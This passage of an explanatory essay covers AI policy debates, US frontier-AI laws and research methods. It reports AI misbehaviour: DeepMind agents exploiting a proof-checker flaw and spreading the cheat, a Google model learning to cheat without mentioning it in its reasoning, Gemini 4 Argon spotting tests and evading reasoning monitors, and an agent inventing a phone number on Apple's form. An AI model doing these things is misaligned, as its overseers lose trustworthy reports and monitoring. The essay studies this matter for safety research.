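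The balance between attackers and defenders doesn't depend on how fast the economy adopts AI either, and it may differ from one danger to another. Kapoor and Narayanan's encouraging examples come from computer security. In biology, Fist and colleagues think AI will help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried because of the practical obstacles, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices supports their view somewhat, at least for the models of that summer. Both groups want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so the disagreement matters less for policy.

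Resilience is weakest against loss of human control, because it assumes that people will still be able to make repairs after an attack or accident. In the joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team expected other ways of controlling AI to fail as systems became increasingly superhuman, so it thought solving alignment (training AI to behave as people intend) was extremely important. This objection depends mainly on how capable AI eventually becomes. It would still apply if superhuman AI arrived slowly, although people would have longer to find an answer.

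### An extraordinary intervention in June 2026

In early June, within weeks of the exchange, the Trump administration issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Kapoor and Narayanan had already described a rumoured order of this kind as fairly low on their scale, and thought it could give defenders useful time if officials did it well.

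The next step was much higher on the scale. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow weakness didn't justify withdrawing them, and the administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users, so it withdrew the models everywhere. After two weeks of negotiation, the government let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

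This intervention had all three features. Officials acted on a possible danger. Their decision burdened people who had done nothing wrong, including the Canadian developers at a legal technology company, which sued the government. Congress had no part in the decision, and members of both parties wrote to ask about its legal basis. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's leading models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible.

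The episode is good evidence that governments can use such powers badly, but weaker evidence against limits on release in general. Anthropic said afterwards that it had blocked the jailbreak, which it might have been slower to do without pressure, though nobody can know whether the two weeks prevented an attack. Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed compulsory testing by outside experts, with governments able to stop high-risk releases. He objected to a process without clear rules.

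Fist and colleagues suggest that Fable's release might not have led to restrictions if important software had been secure at the start of the year and experts had been able to repair new faults quickly. On this account, this kind of resilience can partly replace limits on models, because a society that can absorb more damage can safely allow more powerful ones. People who hold the rapid transformation view therefore have their own reason to pay for resilience.

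### How likely must rapid change be before preparing pays?

Suppose preparing for rapid change costs 10 units. If rapid change comes, it does 200 units of damage to an unprepared society and 100 to a prepared one. If it doesn't come, there is no damage and the 10 units are wasted. With *p* as the chance of rapid change, the expected costs are

preparing: 10 + 100*p*
not preparing: 200*p*

Preparing is cheaper when *p* is above 10%. More generally, the break-even chance is the cost of preparing divided by the damage it would prevent.

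Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, unlike the figures an insurer uses to set its prices. They are right that nobody can calculate *p*, but the sum only requires a judgement about whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. How much damage the preparations would prevent is just as uncertain, and people discuss it much less. If the preparations prevented only 20 units instead of 100, the break-even chance would be 50%.

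Preparations also differ from one another in ways that change the answer.

| Preparation | Expected cost of preparing now | Expected cost of the alternative | Preparing now pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be made early and does no harm | 10 + 100*p* | 200*p* | 10% |
| Does 20 units of harm if change is slow | 30 + 80*p* | 200*p* | 25% |
| Works just as well if people wait for a clear sign | 10 + 100*p* | 110*p* | Never, unless rapid change is certain |
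| Can wait, but there is an even chance that people miss the sign | 10 + 100*p* | 155*p* | 18% |
| Must be made early, but brings 8 units of benefit whatever happens | 2 + 100*p* | 200*p* | 2% |

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the harmful kind. In their founding essay, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, since the likely problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality. A strict licensing system, for example, might leave a few large companies in control of a technology that many could have used safely. If the harm were 40 units instead of 20, the break-even chance would rise to about 36%.

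A limit on one particular model can usually wait until the model exists, provided someone is ready to test it, but other preparations take too long to leave until then. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, each would need a way to check what the other was doing with its chips. Fist and colleagues report that even on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on the technology for this. They warn that without it, pacing AI could in practice mean pausing it.

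Waiting to prepare is safe only if people will notice the signs of rapid progress. If that progress happens inside a company that keeps it secret, a government that planned to prepare later will be unprepared. This is why the break-even chance in the table is 18% rather than "never". Better information reduces this risk and lets governments postpone the more expensive and harmful measures.

Actual estimates fall on both sides of these figures. Ege Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 would justify every preparation in the table except the harmful one and the one that can safely wait. According to Thompson, Jack Clark puts the chance that recursive self-improvement arrives by 2028 at 60%, which would also justify the harmful one. Neither man was estimating exactly what *p* stands for here, and the table's costs are invented, but the gap between the two estimates suggests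 where disagreement is likely. People with very different forecasts can agree on useful preparations with small downsides, but they are likely to keep disagreeing about those with large ones until the evidence brings their forecasts closer together.

### What the two camps endorsed together

In their joint essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team backed several policies they considered sensible however fast AI develops. They gave only brief reasons for most of them, but each also follows from both groups' wider arguments.

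| Policy | Why it helps if AI is normal | Why it helps if change is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety measures | Customers, researchers and regulators can find faults as AI spreads | Outsiders can see whether safeguards are keeping up with abilities |
| Independent auditors check systems during and after training | Companies have an interest in flattering their own products | A model may be dangerous before anyone releases it |
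| The law protects whistleblowers and independent safety researchers | They can expose ordinary negligence | They may be the only people able to reveal a hidden danger |
| Governments build technical expertise | Officials can help organisations defend themselves and write better rules | Officials can recognise rapid progress and respond in time |
| Governments watch for rapid progress in secret | Institutions can't oversee what they don't know about | Secrecy could prevent any coordinated response |

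Watching for secret progress is the most surprising item, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. For them the policy is an inexpensive precaution in case they are wrong about AI, and it could also produce evidence that they are right. If inspectors watched AI companies automate their research for several years and saw only modest gains, that would seriously weaken the rapid transformation view.

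The groups also agreed that today's AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wrote that people should treat any system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. The *AI 2027* team would consider handing important decisions to AI one day, if it had been rigorously proven safe. Both groups also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders would learn to use it, so adoption has some support even among people who don't expect AI to be normal.

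The two camps could agree on these policies more easily because most of them restrict very little. A company that publishes its safety plan can still train any model it likes. They could accept the whole list and still disagree completely about what a government should do if an auditor found that AI research was accelerating out of control.

### What has become law

American states have adopted more of the list than Congress has. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, two months before the joint essay appeared. New York amended its law in 2026, and Illinois enacted one on 6 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks,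 report on new models before or when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

Only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin in 2028. California's bill once included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them, along with several other duties, to reduce opposition. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company that promised very little could therefore pass easily. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, since no leading developer is likely to stay out of all three states.

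California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, while New York's law doesn't. Under SB 53, any employee can report a breach of the law, and those responsible for managing the most serious risks can report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds important gaps. The protection excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test for dangers. To count as catastrophic, a danger has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in a single incident. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, which is little for a large AI company, though the employee could also sue.

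SB 53 partly helps California watch for secret progress. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these summaries are confidential, and legislators dropped an earlier plan to publish the assessments. The state therefore depends on what each company chooses to report. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only one developer, OpenAI, that met both the computing and revenue thresholds for large developers. If OpenAI was the only one, Anthropic, whose acceleration METR measured later that year, did not have to send California a summary.

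Congress has passed none of this. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside verification nationwide. Developers would also have to give the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. The White House has added to the government's expertise without new legislation. In July it set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to software weaknesses that AI finds. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials.

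The November elections may help, since Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. These changes would bring the bill closer to what the two camps asked for in 2025. Obernolte hadn't agreed to them by 1 December, and the bill would still need President Trump's signature.

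## What should researchers study if today's systems will soon be replaced?

Auditors and legislators need evidence about AI, but much of the most careful evidence concerns models that few people would still choose. In medicine, a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while developers replace a family of models every six to nine months. By the time the results appear, the model may be one to four generations old.

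Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical papers on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. They could work out the age of a named model in about half of the papers. Between the first and last quarters of that period, the average gap between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication grew from about four months to eighteen. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. Researchers have been switching to newer models, but only a little over half as fast as needed to stop the gap growing.

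The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for papers posted before peer review. The choice of model seems to explain more of this gap than the slowness of careful work. In 62% of the trials, the developer had already stopped updating the whole family of models. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research, although there were only 22 such trials. The study may exaggerate the problem because it counts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 as one family, and ChatGPT has long since moved to newer models. But half of the trials didn't report which version was tested, so nobody can repeat them exactly.

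### Which findings last?

A test score describes one model with particular settings, so it can go out of date with the next release. An explanation of why models behave a certain way stays valid as long as the cause remains. Findings about people and institutions can outlast several generations of AI, because habits and rules usually change more slowly than software.

One experiment can produce findings about both an AI agent and the institutions it deals with. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a phone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. They learned how much help that particular agent needed, and also that Apple failed to notice an invented phone number on the form.

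| Subject of the finding | Example from 2025 or 2026 | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| One model's performance | An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 needed avoidable help only once to publish an app | A better model |
| A mechanism | Penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat silently | A different way of training or monitoring models |
| Human behaviour | Headlines about extinction didn't make readers dismiss AI's present harms | A lasting change in what people know or believe about AI |
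| An institution | Apple approved an app submitted with an invented phone number | Stricter checks by Apple |

Similarly, the success rates in the 2025 biology trial with novices will probably date sooner than the finding that people struggled with manual work.

In another experiment of this mixed kind, Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them not to cheat. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and word of it spread through the agents' shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, agents submitted many false solutions to the remaining problems. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and another 5% joined in after hesitating. A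 further 24% refused, and some of these reported the agents that were cheating. The remaining 62% never noticed the flaw.

Those percentages may be quite different for the next Gemini model. The way the cheat spread among agents is more likely to recur, because any team of agents that shares useful discoveries can share a harmful one just as quickly.

Even a finding about a mechanism may transfer only in part. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with openly available models. These models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is an attempt to make such results more general. It introduces a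 way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare explanations across models and training methods.

### "Prosaic" alignment, ten years later

The case for studying present systems as a guide to later ones predates ChatGPT. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked his colleagues to suppose that developers would reach AGI mainly by scaling up existing machine learning, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI and put its probability at more than 10%. He thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, because people could start work on it immediately and because AGI was most likely to be prosaic if it came soon, which would leave little time to prepare.

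Christiano also had an answer for people who wanted to wait until the details were clearer. Suppose AGI could have any of several designs, each needing a completely different safety method, and the likeliest design has a 25% chance. Researchers who work on that design now will waste their effort three times out of four. If they waited until they knew the design, they would waste none of it, so each hour of work would be four times as useful on average. In general,

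greatest possible gain from waiting = 1 ÷ probability of the likeliest design

Researchers gain less from waiting if some of their work carries over from one design to another. Waiting also leaves them less time to do the work, and that time may not be enough.

His assumption has held up well so far. The leading models still come from machine learning at a larger scale, and no new theory of intelligence has replaced it. He was less accurate about training methods. He expected developers to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but they first train models to predict text and then add reinforcement learning. Nobody has built strong AGI, so the most important part of the assumption remains untested. Lazar expects transformative AI to resemble present models, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scaling up language models will produce strong AGI.

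Research on the much weaker systems of 2016 identified at least one lasting problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed long tests of AI agents and found that reward hacking was common when agents worked entirely alone.

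### Google's accidental experiment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies check this text for signs of cheating or deception. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run at Google that accidentally penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a cheat. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

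Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the features of solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common, but words associated with cheating became 61% less common, so anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

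In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, mentions of cheating were about as common at the end as at the beginning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused them to disappear in the other run.

There is good reason to expect the result to carry over to stronger models, because its explanation doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) also cites earlier experiments in which a monitor's score fell while the behaviour it was meant to detect continued.

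But the same paper notes that the outcome depends on how good the detector is and how hard training pushes against it. Some combinations have produced honest models. Results may also differ between companies. Cheng reports that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, which could make silence easier for Gemini models to learn. If later models stop reasoning in readable text, Google's finding may remain true but have no practical use.

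The advice based on the finding could fail even if the finding is correct. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors. That will not be enough if models learn to hide their cheating anyway, and there is already some evidence that they can learn this from training that judges only their final output.

### Problems that nobody can observe yet

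Some researchers think experiments on present models are the wrong place to start, because the worst problems will appear only in more capable ones. Taylor and colleagues (2016), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that a safety method has to work for systems much more capable than today's. In the long term, it therefore can't depend on an AI not knowing something it could discover or not thinking of a certain strategy.

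Reading a model's reasoning seems to fail this test. Mowshowitz writes that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Part of the protection therefore comes from a weakness that a better model might not have. The method is still valuable, but this is a reason to look for a replacement before it stops working.

Some problems grow with capability, and a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is one of them. A weak model that can't recognise a test can't behave better during it. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than Google's earlier models did. In one case it reasoned that a certain cheat would make it "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and decided not to cheat. That was the right decision, but the reason might not apply when the model thinks nobody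 is studying it. Experiments on 2016 systems could hardly have revealed this problem, although someone could have worked out in advance that it might arise.

Researchers who put theory first get little feedback on whether they have chosen the right problem. They may spend years on a danger that never arises or a design that nobody builds. Christiano also pointed out that it is very hard to prove that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible approach.

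Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by creating a future problem in a present model. In the experiments on openly available models, for example, they gave some models information about possible cheats and then studied what else the models learned. But the artificial version may differ from the real one. Monitors trained on cheats that researchers asked for can miss those that a model discovers during reinforcement learning. Theory and advance preparation are most important for problems that could be irreversible the first time they occur. Where a milder form already exists, experimenting on that makes more sense.

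### How to measure something that keeps changing

The simplest improvement is to run the same test on several generations of models and report the trend as well as the latest score. Suppose three models released six months apart score 40%, 52% and 64%. A paper that reports only the 64% will soon be out of date, but readers who see all three scores have some idea of what to expect from the next model. Rabanser and colleagues did this in their study of agents' reliability.

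A trend can mislead if other things change along with the model, for example if researchers give a newer model better tools, more time to reason or clearer instructions. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such differences can compound. If nine choices each preserve 95% of what a model can do, the result will show only 63% of its ability, and if each preserves 90%, it will show 39%. Yet only 21.2% of the full papers they examined on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details and want funders to require this information and pay for access to the best models.

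Tests also become outdated. According to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it can't measure further progress. They recommend adding new questions to some tests every month, keeping others secret, and having organisations outside the AI companies run both kinds. Researchers also need to give an old test and its replacement to some of the same models so they can compare the results.

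New tests can reveal abilities that older models already had. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning unusually well, but nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant benchmark didn't exist. Someone who tested only newer models might have mistaken an old ability for a new one. Researchers can retest an old model only while it remains available, so companies could help by keeping retired models accessible to them.

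Slow studies can adapt too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that a medical trial could commit to using the newest available model when it registers, or treat the model as a part that researchers can replace. The trial would then test a way of working, such as having a doctor consult an AI before making a diagnosis, whichever model the doctor uses. But if a trial with 1,200 patients uses four models, it may have only 300 patients for each, which could be enough to judge the way of working but too few to compare the models.

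### Open-world evaluations

Some of the most informative tasks are too long, messy or expensive to repeat hundreds of times. For these, Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations". An agent gets one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually with real websites, services or customers. Researchers can help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human, but they record each intervention. They then study the logs of the agent's actions instead of reducing the result to a score.

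In the App Store experiment, the agent had to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit everything for review. This took it about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent reorganised this checking unprompted and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

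The logs also showed that the agent had made up the phone number, although it had asked for help with the login details. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple approved the app would have missed all of this. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in very large numbers.

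A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Open-world evaluations are also poor at ranking models, since luck may affect the results more than differences between the models do. Researchers can't measure progress by repeating the same evaluation every year, because the internet will contain more information that helps the agent, possibly including an account of the first test. Open-world evaluations therefore work best alongside benchmarks, which are better for measuring trends.

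Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were testing it. They argue that this is acceptable in a test of ability, since an agent can't publish an app just by knowing that it is being tested. Telling the agent would be a serious flaw in a test of honesty. They also told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number.

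Rabanser and colleagues advise other researchers to say exactly what ability they are testing, record human help, publish the logs, watch for problems while the agent works, rehearse beforehand and report the cost. When Google announced in May that agents had built an operating system, it gave the cost but not the logs. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues want universities, nonprofits and governments to run more of these evaluations themselves.

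### How separate are AI ethics and AI safety?

People who study present harms and people who study future dangers would ideally share these methods, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that most collaborations stay within one field. Of the conference papers in its sample, 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both. Among pairs of one safety specialist and one ethics specialist, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

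The division is real, but some figures make it look deeper than it is. Among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used both kinds of term. The paper emphasises that a small elite connects the two fields, because 58% of the shortest routes between them pass through the best-connected 1% of researchers. When the labels are assigned at random, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the general pattern of co-authorship. Researchers can also read and use one another's work without writing papers together.

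The paper describes the familiar complaint that AI safety distracts from present harms, as well as one about AI ethics. Some engineers say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. This second complaint is easier to address, because researchers can turn a broad demand into a specific test. For example, the paper suggests a shared benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

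### How each view would divide the money

A funder has to consider how soon a study will produce results and how long those results will stay useful. Suppose three studies cost the same. A test of one model takes 3 months and is then worth 10 units a month. A study of how hospitals check AI's advice takes 24 months and is then worth 8 units a month, and a study of why models hide cheating takes 12 months and is then worth 5 units a month. The table shows each study's total value over seven years. On both dynamic views, a new model replaces the tested one after 9 months. On the rapid transformation view, hospitals and training methods also change beyond recognition after three years.

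| Study | Static view | Normal technology view | Rapid transformation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one model | 810 | 60 | 60 |
| How hospitals check AI's advice | 480 | 480 | 96 |
| Why models hide cheating | 360 | 360 | 120 |

The numbers are invented, and different ones could easily change the order. But they show why someone with a static view would put most of the money into testing current products, while someone who expects AI to be a normal technology would pay for long studies of the people and institutions that use it. Someone who expects rapid transformation would need research that finishes soon and applies to more capable systems. Sarma and colleagues add that if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, even annual assessments will be too slow to guide decisions.

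Funders also care about which harms a study might prevent. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano limited one set of grants to the danger that AI will have irreversible, unintended effects on society, "rather than causing short-term problems". Yet his argument for prosaic alignment supports studying existing systems. A person can therefore study today's models entirely for the sake of the future, and the work may still help people now. A better way to detect hidden cheating, for instance, would help a hospital find out whether its software has really checked a patient's records.
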